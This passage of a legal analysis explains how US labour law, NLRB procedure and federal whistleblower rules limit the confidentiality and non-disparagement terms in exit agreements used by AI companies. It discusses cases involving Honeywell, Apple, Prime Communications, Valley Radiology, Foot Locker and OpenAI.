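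A nondisclosure term cannot lawfully cover pay, hours, workload, discipline or safety at work, and it cannot stop anyone from complaining to the NLRB. It also cannot cover the terms of staff equity, because equity is pay. An engineer can tell colleagues how many units they received, when the units vest and what happens to them when someone leaves. The company may keep its negotiations with a new investor confidential because they are business information, even though they affect what the units are worth.

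How the employee got the information also matters. Key repeated an older rule that employees may use what they learn in the normal course of their work, but have no right to use the employer's private or confidential records. In *Fiorenza Dental Group, LLC* (2025), Judge Geoffrey Carter considered an Indiana dental practice whose handbook listed "compensation data" as an example of confidential information. Lacy Baker, a dental assistant, saw her colleagues' hourly pay in a spreadsheet that a coworker had opened on an office computer, and told another assistant about the differences in pay. The practice investigated and fired her. Carter found the policy unlawful but upheld the firing because, he said, the Act did not protect the activity she was fired for.

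### The challenge to Stericycle

Honeywell has asked the Board to overturn *Stericycle*, and the General Counsel's office agrees. In June 2026, Erik Brinker, the NLRB lawyer who had argued the case against Honeywell at the hearing, sided with the company on its hiring contract. He wrote in *Counsel for the General Counsel's Answering Brief to Respondent's Exceptions* that a reasonable employee who read the whole contract, including its title about trade secrets, would not think it restricted Section 7 activity.

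Brinker's point is fair for "knowledge, data, information", which appears in a list of technical terms. It is much weaker for the phrase about employees' identities, which he did not specifically defend. He also argued that *Stericycle* leaves nearly every workplace rule open to challenge, makes it harder for employers to prevent harassment, and especially burdens small businesses that cannot afford a labour lawyer. The harassment argument has little bearing on trade secrets. Honeywell could have met Key's objections by deleting a few phrases and adding a sentence about pay.

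Brinker asked for a "more balanced approach" without saying exactly what it would be. The law firm Benesch presumes the General Counsel wants to return to *Boeing*. Taft's *A New NLRB Majority* (2026) expects a less strict test but is unsure it will be *Boeing*, which critics also faulted for its complexity. As of early December 2026, the Board does not appear to have ruled on Honeywell's request. It upheld a Tesla rule on the use of company technology that autumn, but under a separate 2019 precedent, according to Law360's *NLRB Backs Tesla In Workplace Tech Rule Row*. *Stericycle* is still the law, and Carey told regional offices in August to keep applying existing precedent.

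The NLRB has become less inclined to litigate such cases, however. In a February 2026 memo, its General Counsel called it inefficient to pursue cases that concern only the wording of a rule, with no sign that the company had enforced it or that it had affected anyone. The General Counsel said regional offices should settle these cases promptly, and should dismiss the charge or ask for its withdrawal if the company changes or drops the rule, according to Orr & Reno's *NLRB General Counsel Updates Case Handling Guidance*. So an AI company employee with a good case against a vague definition might get the company to rewrite it, but probably won't get a ruling.

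### Apple's settlements

The nearest example from a large technology company is Apple's confidentiality rules. Ashley Gjovik, a former employee, filed a charge about them in October 2021, and NLRB prosecutors issued a complaint almost three years later. The *Corrected Complaint and Notice of Hearing* (2024) quotes the rules the prosecutors challenged. A page on Apple's intranet defined confidential information as "anything not explicitly, publicly, or purposefully disclosed by Apple". Apple's confidentiality agreement covered "all information not generally known outside Apple and/or kept confidential by Apple", and its examples included compensation, training and recruiting.

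Apple's separate statement for departing employees repeated this definition almost word for word and kept their obligations in force until the information became public. The prosecutors also challenged that statement and a checklist for departing employees that gave organisation charts as an example of what they had to keep secret.

The parties settled in April 2025, according to the docket, the NLRB's *Apple Inc*. It lists Crystal Carey, who was then in private practice and is now General Counsel, among Apple's lawyers. The NLRB's *Notice to Employees* sets out what Apple agreed to:

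- It gave up the intranet definition.
- It rewrote the definition in the confidentiality agreement to exclude wages, hours and working conditions.
- It replaced the statement for leavers with one that uses the new definition.
- It made clear that staff may communicate about labour disputes, but they still need approval to publish articles about Apple's products or services.

The deal covered employees nationwide (Bloomberg Law, *Apple to Clarify Confidentiality Pacts in Labor Board Deal*, 2025) and required Apple to keep a post on a public website indefinitely (Banks, *Apple Agrees To Revise Some Worker Policies In NLRB Deal*, 2025). A similar case might bring less publicity today, because the February 2026 memo reserves nationwide postings for egregious or repeat offenders (Perkins Coie, *NLRB General Counsel Issues Case Handling Guidance*).

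The settlement leaves a significant gap because Apple promised not to use overly broad definitions "without contemporaneously notifying employees" of their rights, so it may apparently keep a broad definition if it adds a suitable notice. Settlements also set no precedent, but AI staff can still use this one as a comparison. Apple is very secretive about its products, and if it can manage with a definition that leaves out working conditions, an AI company will find it hard to argue that it needs a broader one.

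Gjovik had filed two other charges. In September 2025 the NLRB dismissed one and part of the other, then issued an amended complaint on the rest in its *Order Severing Cases, Amended Complaint and Notice of Hearing*. A second settlement followed in 2026. The account of that settlement comes from Gjovik, who brought the charges, so the 2025 notice is better evidence of what Apple was willing to accept.

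### Hard cases at an AI company

Information about an AI company's safety work often concerns both its products and its staff. No ruling appears to address such information directly, so the analysis below applies the reasoning in *Honeywell* and the earlier cases on protected activity.

An AI company can probably keep most of its internal safety test results confidential. A finding that an unreleased model gave useful help with making a pathogen, for example, is information about a product, and there are good reasons not to publish the details. An employee who got a bad review for refusing to skip a test can still complain about the review without revealing any results, though outsiders may find the complaint less convincing.

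Whether an employer may keep an incident report confidential depends on what the incident was. A report that an AI agent broke into a customer's system is about the product and the customer, while a report that a content reviewer collapsed after a double shift is about working conditions. Many reports are about both. If a report on a security failure notes that the engineer on call had been awake for thirty hours, the engineer can probably talk about having been awake that long but not about the security flaw. Talking from memory is also much safer than copying the report, which is a company record.

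**Staffing of safety teams.** Employees have their best argument here. Key's ruling supports a right to share coworkers' names, and the size of a team affects each member's workload. A former employee could reasonably claim protection for saying that the team had shrunk from thirty people to twelve but was expected to do the same work. The company would reply that staff numbers show competitors where it is investing. That might justify keeping a chart that matches named people to unreleased projects secret, but it is a poor reason to forbid all discussion of staffing. The Apple case did not settle the question, since the notice does not mention the leavers' checklist.

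Staff messages about deadlines often combine an unannounced launch date, which the company can keep secret, with complaints about long hours, which it can't. A former employee can say that the team worked every weekend for two months to meet a deadline, without naming the product or the date. Publishing the messages themselves is riskier, because they may contain technical details and the company may treat them as its records.

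If the Board returns to a standard like *Boeing*, employers will probably have more freedom to keep staffing and deadlines confidential, unless the contract explicitly forbids discussing working conditions.

### Why savings clauses often fail

Companies often try to protect broad wording with a savings clause, as Meta did. Honeywell's exit agreement had a better one than most. It was in bold type, allowed people to report violations to any government agency, and expressly permitted activity protected by the NLRA. Key still held that it did not make the agreement's terms lawful.

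Her main reason was that ordinary employees don't know what the NLRA protects. She gave the example of a current employee who asks a former colleague to sign a petition to the federal workplace safety agency about unsafe conditions. The Act protects signing it. But the former colleague has promised not to disparage Honeywell, to tell the company if anyone outside government asks them for information about a possible legal claim, and to let a company representative sit in on the conversation. If they break the agreement, they lose 90% of their severance benefits and owe Honeywell's legal fees. Someone in that position will probably not sign, even if the savings clause permits it in theory.

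The clause also contradicted page 4 of the agreement, where Honeywell permitted all protected activity. The clause, on page 6, forbade people to discuss the agreement with other employees, which is protected activity. Permission to talk to government agencies did not solve the problem, because employees usually have to gather information from one another before they can bring a claim.

The savings clause did not help the hiring contract, which had no such clause and bound employees whether or not they signed the exit agreement. The hiring contract preserved certain whistleblower rights, but Key did not think employees would understand from this that they could discuss their wages.

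Brinker pointed out that Honeywell had expressly allowed people to file charges and cooperate with investigations. The best thing a company could add is probably a plain list of the subjects employees have a right to discuss. Even that may not be enough if the rest of the contract contradicts it. Apple's agreement had a footnote preserving the right to speak about "wages, hours, or working conditions as legally permitted", but the paragraph it was attached to listed compensation as proprietary information. The words "as legally permitted" also left employees to work out what the law allowed. The NLRB prosecutors did not object to the footnote, but they still challenged the paragraph. The case settled, so no judge decided whether the footnote was enough.

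### A broad and a narrow nondisclosure term

The two terms below are invented for comparison. The first is broad:

> "I will never disclose any non-public information about the company, including its technology, finances, personnel and internal communications."

The second is narrow:

> "I will not disclose the company's model weights, source code, unreleased research methods or customer data, unless the company has made them public. I may discuss pay, equity, hours, staffing, workload and safety at work with anyone, including colleagues, unions, journalists and the NLRB."

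The biggest problem in the broad term is the phrase "any non-public information", because almost everything an employee knows about their own pay and treatment is non-public. The list after "including" only gives examples, so it doesn't limit the promise. The word "personnel" makes the term worse by naming a protected subject. According to Brinker, the Board in *Shamrock Foods* struck down a nondisclosure term that defined confidential information to include "personnel or corporate information". "Finances" could easily include salaries, and "internal communications" would cover staff complaining to each other about a deadline.

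The narrow term covers only the items it lists, and none of them is a working condition. It would probably be lawful without its second sentence, but that sentence helps because readers can understand it without knowing labour law. Adding the same sentence to the broad term would improve it but not fully fix it, because the signer would still have promised to keep "personnel" information secret and might not know which part applies.

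A company could probably add "results of unreleased safety tests" to the narrow list and still comply with the NLRA. A former researcher who wanted to report a dangerous result would then have to rely on whistleblower law.

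## Filing a charge: deadlines, procedure and remedies

Anyone can file an unfair labour practice charge with the NLRB, whether or not they received the exit agreement themselves. Filing is free and doesn't require a lawyer. A signer worried about breaking a promise of secrecy could ask a union or a colleague to file instead, though someone still has to give the agency a copy of the agreement. The company receives a copy of the charge, so it will know who filed.

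The form is short and requires the employer's name, address, line of business and approximate number of staff, the part of the Act the employer allegedly broke, and a description of what happened. Charges over exit agreements normally cite Section 8(a)(1). The description can be a sentence or two saying that the company offered departing employees an agreement on a certain date and that the agreement's non-disparagement and confidentiality terms are too broad.

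*New Agency Wide Docketing Protocol* (Cowen, 2025) gave filers two weeks to submit a timeline of events, the relevant documents, and a list of witnesses with a summary of what each would say. A regional office may dismiss the charge if they miss the deadline. This is hard for someone trying to prove why a company fired them, but much easier for someone who objects to the wording of a contract, who needs the agreement, the email it came with and the date. Valley Radiology, the medical practice whose case may decide the future of *McLaren Macomb*, admitted in its first formal answer that it had sent the agreement.

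### From investigation to court

Most new charges first go onto a list of unassigned cases. Staff look at the filer's evidence and either dismiss the charge or keep it on the list until an investigator has time for it. The investigator then collects more detailed evidence from the filer. Under *Case Handling Guidance* (Carey, 2026), the investigator should ask the company for evidence only once the filer's evidence suggests a violation.

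The regional director then decides whether the charge has merit. More than half of all charges end in withdrawal or dismissal, and most charges with merit settle, according to the NLRB's *Unfair Labor Practice Charges Filed Each Year*. If the company will not settle, the region issues a complaint. J. J. Keller's *How are unfair labor practice cases processed* gives the General Counsel's target for issuing the complaint as 7 to 15 weeks after the charge is filed, but recent exit-agreement cases have taken much longer.

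If the regional office dismisses a charge, the person who filed it has two weeks to appeal to the General Counsel's Office of Appeals, which handles about 2,000 cases a year, according to the NLRB's *Investigate Charges*. The appeal can include new information. Appeals rarely succeed, according to Law360's *NLRB Offices Pursue Charges At Varying Rates, Data Show* (2022). Courts do not review the General Counsel's decision because the Act gives the General Counsel "final authority" over whether to issue a complaint. The employee also cannot sue under the NLRA, so a strong case can fail before any judge reads the agreement.

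A court may still have to consider the NLRA if the company sues first. In *Kaiser Steel v. Mullins* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a company sued over a promise could defend itself by arguing that the promise broke federal labour law. That case concerned a different part of the Act, but a former employee sued for criticising an AI company could make a similar argument. Because this defence arises only after the company sues, it is little help to someone who wants to know before speaking whether the agreement is enforceable.

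If the region issues a complaint, NLRB lawyers prosecute the case at public expense. The employee may bring a lawyer but does not need one. The hearing can be brief when the main evidence is a contract. For example, the hearing in the case against Prime Communications, the Texas phone retailer, took one day. The losing side can appeal the judge's decision to the Board, and then to a federal appeals court.

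### The six-month limit

Section 10(b) of the Act bars a complaint about anything that happened more than six months before the employee filed the charge and served a copy on the company. If an AI company emails an exit agreement to an engineer on 1 June 2026, a charge about that offer has to reach both the NLRB and the company by 1 December 2026. The regional office normally sends the company its copy, but the filer is legally responsible for making sure this happens, so filing on the last day is unwise.

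Negotiating with the company does not pause the filing period. If the engineer spends the summer asking for better terms and signs on 15 August, it is still safest to count from 1 June. A government shutdown does not pause the period either. During a shutdown, the NLRB's *General Counsel Memos* page warned that the agency could not extend the time for filing charges, although it had paused most other deadlines.

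The six-month filing deadline is short for this kind of dispute. People often sign because they have no immediate wish to criticise their old employer, and realise what they gave up only when something happens at the company years later. By then, the deadline for an ordinary charge about the offer has long passed.

### Agreements signed years ago

Former employees in that position can argue that the company is still breaking the law by keeping the agreement in force. Spencer Smith signed his agreement with Prime on 26 November 2019. If the filing period had started that day, it would have ended in May 2020. He filed on 3 January 2023 and won.

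Judge Laws had extended *McLaren Macomb* in a footnote to cover keeping such terms in force, so in her view Prime was violating the Act throughout the six months before Smith filed.

The NLRB decision does not discuss the Section 10(b) time limit, which is a defence that a company can lose by failing to raise it. The case shows that a very late charge can succeed, but it does not settle what would happen if an AI company's lawyers raised the limit from the start, as they surely would.

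The employee would have a good argument that the charge is still timely. The Board has long treated keeping an unlawful workplace rule in force as a continuing violation, however old the rule is, and a lifelong promise of silence restricts the employee in much the same way.

The company would probably rely on *Local Lodge No. 1424 v. NLRB* (1960). In that case, an employer signed a contract with a union that lacked majority support, and nobody filed a charge within six months. The Supreme Court held that the NLRB could not attack the later enforcement of the contract, because the contract's only defect was that the union lacked majority support when it was signed.

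Under *McLaren Macomb*, that ruling should not defeat a challenge to an old exit agreement, because the violation lies in the agreement's wording, which can still be read today. If the Board returned to *Baylor*, the ruling would be a serious obstacle, because the circumstances of the offer would fall outside the six-month period. The General Counsel's explicit-waiver test looks at wording, so the maintenance argument could survive for a promise not to help with other people's claims. A former employee with an old agreement therefore has even more to lose from a change in the test than someone who received an offer last month.

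The General Counsel's office has also become less interested in old agreements. In a 2023 memo, since withdrawn, it told regional offices to apply *McLaren Macomb* to agreements people had already signed, according to Perkins Coie's *Labor Law Today*. Carey's February 2026 guidance advises against pursuing workplace rules that a company has not enforced. It does not mention exit agreements, but a busy regional office might well treat an old agreement the same way.

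A recent threat would make the charge much stronger. If a company writes to a former employee in 2026 to remind them of a promise from 2022, the letter may be a separate violation with its own six-month filing deadline. The letter is also evidence that the promise is affecting someone.

### How long two cases took

The dates below come from the NLRB decision in *Prime Communications* and from Bandini's brief in the Valley Radiology case.

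| Step | Prime Communications | Valley Radiology |
|---|---|---|
| Company sends the agreement | 26 November 2019 | 25 July 2023 |
| Employee files a charge | 3 January 2023 | 25 August 2023 |
| Region issues a complaint | 6 November 2023 | 10 September 2025 |
| Hearing | 18 March 2024 | 27 January 2026 |
| Judge's decision | 26 June 2024 | 3 March 2026 |
| Board's decision | 7 April 2026 | Apparently still pending in early December 2026 |

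Smith waited three years and three months, and the case was before the Board for more than half of that time. The Board could not decide cases for most of 2025 because President Trump had fired member Gwynne Wilcox in January, leaving it with fewer than the three members it needs. By October 2025 it had a backlog of about 500 cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Board Plucks ‘Low-Hanging Fruit’ Since Quorum Restored*.

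In the Valley Radiology case, Leena Mammen filed her charge a month after the practice sent her the agreement. The regional office took more than two years to issue a complaint, though the important evidence was two paragraphs of a contract. The judge then ruled within six months.

If the Board took as long over Mammen's case as it did over Smith's, it would rule around the end of 2027, but it will probably be quicker. The Board has cut its backlog from 591 cases to 292 since January 2026, when it became able to decide cases again, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The NLRB Announced a Backlog Victory and Left Out the Dismissals* (2026). The Republican majority also has a reason to decide Mammen's case, since the General Counsel and the company both want *McLaren Macomb* overruled.

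A court appeal would add to these times. The Sixth Circuit took until September 2024 to rule on the Board's February 2023 decision in *McLaren Macomb*.

### What a successful charge brings

In *Prime Communications*, the Board gave the company fourteen days to rescind the unlawful wording and write to every former employee who had signed to say it would not give effect to those terms. Prime also had to post a notice at its Texas site for sixty days, distribute it electronically if it usually communicated with staff that way, and file a sworn statement that it had complied.

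The individual letters matter because a statement made elsewhere may not count as notice to the people who signed. Before the complaint, Prime had apparently assured the regional office that the terms in Smith's agreement were "no longer in effect", but nobody had told Smith. Judge Laws did not count a statement in Prime's legal papers as notice to Smith. By the same reasoning, an AI company probably does not do enough by announcing in an interview or an online forum that it will not enforce its old terms, because some people who signed will never see the announcement.

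Prime did not have to pay a fine, because the NLRB has no power to impose one. A company risks fines only if a court of appeals has enforced the Board's order and the company then disobeys it. Losing a case about wording is therefore a small burden for a company the size of Meta or OpenAI, which would have to send some letters, post a notice and pay its own lawyers. The company could also offer a narrower term to people who have already left, but they would have little reason to sign unless it paid them again.

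The General Counsel's office, which was still under President Biden's appointee when Laws heard the case, had also asked for a procedure for employees whose company sues them under an unlawful term. It would have let them get the lawsuit withdrawn and recover their legal costs. Laws replied that only the Board could create a new remedy, and the Board's order does not include one.

An employee who refused to sign an agreement might get a second offer without the unlawful terms. In Mammen's case, Judge Giannasi ordered Valley Radiology to make her such an offer, but refused to make the practice cancel the rest of her bonus debt. She would still have to release her legal claims to keep the money, but she would no longer have to promise silence. Bandini supported this remedy on behalf of the General Counsel. Such an offer could be worth a lot to a departing AI employee who refused a cash payment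 because of a non-disparagement term.

Vested equity should be easier to recover than Mammen's bonus, which she had not finished earning. HR Law Watch explained that the NLRB's traditional remedy is to put the employee back where they would have been without the violation, usually through back pay and reinstatement. If a company cancelled vested units because someone refused unlawful terms, restoring the units would be the obvious equivalent. Neither of these cases tested that, since neither company took away anything the employee had already earned.

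The employee is less certain to recover knock-on losses, such as those from missing a share sale and having to borrow money to pay a tax bill. In *Thryv* (2022), the Board extended its remedies to financial harm that was a direct or foreseeable result of a violation. Murphy and Mayer have said they apply that decision only because they lacked a third vote to overrule it, and they may now have one. According to Perkins Coie, regional offices already use a stricter standard in settlements, requiring a "sufficiently clear" link between the violation and the loss.

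Most employees with a valid charge will get a settlement instead of an order. Under current guidance, regional offices should approve lawful terms that both sides accept, and in some cases the company can settle without admitting it broke the law. An employee who mainly wants to speak freely may want to seek a promise to notify everyone who signed the exit terms, since a company may prefer to release one person quietly.

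### Backlog, staffing and dismissals in 2026

A strong charge can fail in 2026 for reasons unrelated to the agreement. When Crystal Carey took over as General Counsel on 7 January, the regional offices had 18,221 cases awaiting investigation and a decision, nearly 10,000 of them more than six months old. Carey has since cut open cases by more than half, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* (2026).

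Much of that reduction seems to have come from dismissals. The NLRB dismissed 8,561 charges in the fiscal year ending in September 2026, 49% more than the year before, according to Bureaucracy Times's analysis of agency data. Dismissals made up 47% of closed cases, compared with 22% to 30% in each of the previous nine years. Settlements fell to their lowest level in the ten years of data.

These figures cover every kind of charge, including charges against unions, and do not include the reasons for dismissal. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, found that charges workers filed against employers were 10.7 percentage points more likely to be dismissed between January 2025 and April 2026 than in 2024. A change this large is hard to explain by weak charges alone, although some of the dismissed charges were surely weak and a backlog that old probably contained many that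 their filers had given up on.

The new intake system is one likely cause. Regional offices have dismissed charges because filers did not repeat on a questionnaire information they had already submitted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Glitches in New NLRB Docketing System Lead to Case Dismissals* (2026). In another case, a lawyer for a fired Trader Joe's worker missed the two-week deadline because, he said, the letter announcing it never arrived. The first message he received from the agency was the dismissal, and he spent nearly two hours on a letter to get the charge reinstated. When a union lawyer described the questionnaire dismissals to Cowen, who had introduced the system, Cowen agreed that they should not happen.

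The NLRB said in January that the two-week period was long-standing practice, that the standard for dismissal had not changed, and that dismissals would not become more frequent. The first claim is partly right, but union lawyers and agency employees told Bloomberg Law that offices used to apply the deadline unevenly and that enforcement is now strict everywhere.

A departing employee can avoid most of these problems by preparing the agreement and a timeline before filing, completing any questionnaire even if it covers the same information, and calling the regional office if no letter arrives within a few days. If a charge is wrongly dismissed near the end of the six-month filing period, it may be too late to file again.

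Delays from staff shortages are harder to avoid. Only two of the agency's 26 regional offices had enough staff for their workload, according to personnel information Bloomberg Law reviewed in the spring. Law360's *NLRB Closes Memphis Subregional Office* reported that the agency has also closed its Memphis office to save money. Regional employees mostly like the new system because cases now wait on a list instead of on their desks, but filers still have to wait.

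### Constitutional challenges

Companies can also challenge the NLRB's structure as unconstitutional. In August 2025, the Fifth Circuit upheld the freeze on the NLRB's case against SpaceX because the company was likely to show that federal law made Board members and the agency's judges too hard for the President to dismiss. The Fifth Circuit covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so the ruling is most useful to companies based there. Two months later, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where most large AI developers are based, enforced an NLRB order despite similar objections.

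The Supreme Court has since overruled the 1935 precedent that let Congress protect members of independent agencies from dismissal (*Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026, as reported by Labor Relations Update). This may make it harder for companies to halt cases. If the President can dismiss Board members at will, companies can no longer object that those members are protected, and the agency can continue hearing cases. Whether the NLRB's judges can keep their own protection from dismissal is a separate question. Prime raised it too late for the Board to consider, but a better-prepared company would raise it before the first hearing.

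The more lasting effect of *Slaughter* for employees is that a President who dislikes the Board's approach to exit agreements can now replace its members before their terms end. Board law already changes from one administration to the next, and it may change faster.

Employers can also challenge how the Board makes law. In March 2026, in a case involving Brown-Forman, the Sixth Circuit rejected the Board's practice of announcing general rules when deciding individual cases. Faegre Drinker (2026) advised employers facing charges that depend on such rules to raise the ruling as early as possible. *McLaren Macomb* looks vulnerable to this objection, since the Board announced a new test in a case it could have decided without one. But the same objection would apply if the current Board used the Valley Radiology case to announce its own test.

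### Charges against AI companies

The NLRB publishes a docket page for each case, including several that involve AI developers or their suppliers. The table lists the cases described in earlier sections and a newer one against Scale AI, which provides training data to AI developers.

| Company | What the charge concerns | Does it concern exit terms? | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Separation agreements in mass layoffs | Yes | Judge ruled against Meta in 2024; awaiting the Board |
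| SpaceX | Severance agreements offered nationwide | Yes | Agency withdrew the complaint in December 2025 |
| Apple | Confidentiality rules, including a statement for leavers | Partly | Settled in April 2025 |
| Microsoft | Firing after a protest over contracts with Israel | No | NLRB lawyers advised dismissal in July 2026 |
| Scale AI | Retaliation for acting with colleagues | No | Open |

An individual filed the Scale AI charge in St Louis on 11 August 2026. The NLRB docket, *Scale AI* (2026), lists it under "Concerted Activities (Retaliation, Discharge, Discipline)", which means the filer alleges that the company punished someone for joint activity of the kind Section 7 protects. The listed allegation does not mention a non-disparagement term, a confidentiality term or AI safety. The docket does not describe the joint activity, which could have been a complaint about pay. Anyone who wants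 to read the charge has to request a copy under the Freedom of Information Act.

The docket lists no activity since the filing, though it does not record everything the agency does. The charge may be waiting for an investigator. If the filer also received an exit agreement, they would need to amend the charge to challenge the agreement's terms. Mammen amended her charge twice, but a new allegation largely unrelated to the original one must meet the six-month limit on its own.

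## Federal whistleblower rules that override confidentiality terms

Several federal laws bar companies from using contracts to stop people from reporting wrongdoing to the government. They generally cover the supervisors and managers whom the NLRA leaves out, so a departing head of safety can use them too. But each protects only certain reports to certain people, and most require the employee to suspect that someone has broken a law.

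### SEC Rule 21F-17

Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) whistleblower programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The programme pays people whose original information leads to a successful enforcement action, and employers may not retaliate against them, as the SEC (2011) explained when it adopted the detailed rules. One of those rules, 21F-17, forbids any "action to impede an individual" from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, according to eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement against such a report breaks the rule. The rule makes an exception for some information about a lawyer's work for a client.

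The rule applies to every "person", so it covers private companies, including AI developers such as OpenAI, which was private throughout the years it used its old exit agreement. In September 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company in Nebraska, $225,000 over its separation agreements. An SEC official said at the time that "both private and public companies" had to comply (SEC, 2023). Monolith's agreements let former staff take part in government investigations but denied them "the right to recover money damages" or other individual relief that an agency awarded, as quoted in National Law Review's *SEC Levies Six Figure Fine Against Private Company*.

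The first case under the rule, *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015), concerned a statement used in internal investigations rather than an exit agreement. KBR, a Texas engineering company, had witnesses sign a promise not to discuss their interviews without "the prior authorization of the Law Department". Anyone who broke it could lose their job. The SEC imposed a $130,000 penalty, although it knew of nobody whom the statement had kept from coming forward and KBR had been using the form since before the rule existed. KBR added a sentence saying that staff could report possible violations to any government agency without asking permission or telling the company, and agreed to try to contact the US employees who had signed the old version.

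In the most recent known case, about 148 people leaving the shoe retailer Foot Locker between July 2020 and June 2024 signed exit agreements that let them file charges with the SEC but waived "the right to receive any award of monetary or other benefits". The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) set the penalty at $148,000. The signers included senior executives, who would have had no Section 7 rights.

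Companies have also broken the rule by requiring departing staff to state that they had filed no complaints with any agency, and by allowing disclosure to the government only when a law or court order required it, according to *SEC brings whistleblower enforcement actions against seven companies* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024). The second restriction stops people from volunteering information, which is how most whistleblowing begins.

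Like *McLaren Macomb*, the rule can make wording unlawful even if nobody has enforced it. But it protects only communication with the SEC. A company can therefore comply by adding a clear exception like KBR's and removing any waiver of awards, and still bar a former employee for life from criticising it in public.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The SEC brought many of these cases under Gary Gensler, its chair until January 2025. The Foot Locker case was the first under his successor, Paul Atkins, who took office in April 2025. Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026), on a law firm's blog, treats the case as a sign that the rule is still a priority for the agency, but one small case in more than a year seems like weak evidence. The SEC's enforcement staff has also shrunk, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement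 2025 Year-End Update* (2026).

Foot Locker's penalty was also small. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026), another law firm's roundup, puts it at about $1,000 per agreement, far less than many companies paid in earlier years. J.P. Morgan's brokerage paid $18 million in January 2024 over confidentiality terms it had given to clients. At Foot Locker's rate, a company with 500 signers would pay about $500,000, roughly the value of one year's equity grant to a single OpenAI employee.

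No court has tested the SEC's reading of the rule, because every company accused so far has settled. The agency's position that companies may not make employees waive whistleblower awards is the most open to challenge. A former Foot Locker executive gave up any award but remained free to talk to the SEC, and a company could argue that such a waiver does not "impede" anyone. The SEC responds that Congress created the awards because people who risk their careers need a reason to come forward.

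### The complaint about OpenAI

In June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, followed it with a letter to Gensler on 1 July, which The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* made public after getting a copy from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa. Kohn's firm summarised the allegations in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

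- The non-disparagement terms made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before they could give confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves secret, even though the agreements broke securities law.
- Staff had to give up whistleblower awards.

The letter also alleged that staff had to tell OpenAI about their communications with regulators, according to Nicodemus (2024). Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper one, and make it notify past and current employees of their right to report.

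If the allegations are accurate, the SEC had good precedents for acting on them, since it had penalised KBR for requiring employees to get consent before disclosing information and Monolith for making departing employees waive whistleblower awards. But the whistleblowers' exhibits are confidential, so outsiders cannot compare their wording with the terms in those cases.

OpenAI's public answers mostly concerned non-disparagement. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reports a spokesperson's statement that the company had updated its documents since May and that its whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* describes a letter to five senators in which Jason Kwon repeated the company's May promise. In these answers, neither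 the spokesperson nor Kwon said whether the old contracts had required consent or a waiver of awards. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* now lists the SEC among the agencies staff can contact, and still forbids revealing trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures.

Grassley (2024) wrote to Sam Altman on 1 August asking for the revised agreements, the number of times staff had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigations since 2023. He wanted answers by 15 August. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

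The outcome of the complaint is unknown. Kohn said in July 2024 that the SEC had responded, but the agency has announced no action against OpenAI over its agreements. The SEC rarely announces that it has closed an investigation, so it may never have opened one, may have dropped it or may still be working on it. It generally has five years to seek a penalty, so it could still act on the agreements OpenAI used in early 2024. OpenAI's changes to its agreements would not prevent this, since Foot Locker paid a penalty even though it had begun removing its waiver before the SEC contacted it.

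### Trade secrets and the Speak Out Act

An employee of an AI company who reports a problem may need to hand over test results, code or other material that the company regards as a trade secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)) gives anyone immunity from liability under federal and state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets included in a court filing made under seal, which keeps the filing from the public. It does not cover disclosures to journalists, former colleagues or outside safety researchers.

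The immunity does not excuse someone who got the material by unlawful means, such as breaking into a computer system. It covers only liability under trade secret law, so the company might still sue for breach of contract, though a court may well refuse to enforce a promise to hide a crime from the authorities. The employee may also have to prove that reporting was their sole purpose. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss a company's claim against an insurance manager who had given company documents to his lawyer, because the facts did not yet show that the immunity applied. An engineer who takes only the few documents that support the report will find it easier to prove their purpose.

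Since May 2016, employers who make or update a contract governing confidential information with an employee or contractor have had to mention the immunity in it or refer to a policy that explains it. A company that omits this notice cannot use the federal Act to recover legal fees or exemplary damages (an extra sum of up to twice its actual loss) from that person. It can still recover the actual loss and seek an order to stop further disclosure. According to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*, a fact sheet from Kohn's firm listed this Act among the laws that OpenAI's agreements potentially violated. If those agreements lacked the notice, OpenAI would not be fined for the omission.

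The Speak Out Act of 2022 bars courts from enforcing a nondisclosure or non-disparagement term in a sexual harassment or sexual assault dispute if the person agreed to the term before the dispute arose. A former AI engineer could therefore tell anyone, including the press, about harassment by a manager despite a promise made on joining the company. The Act would not override a promise in an exit agreement signed after the engineer complained, and it does not cover warnings about AI models.

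### Dangers that break no law

The SEC rule and the trade secret immunity both depend on a suspected violation of law. Suppose a safety researcher finds that an unreleased model can help someone make a pathogen, and executives decide to release it anyway. If no law forbids the release, the researcher has no violation to report. The NLRA probably does not protect a warning about the model either.

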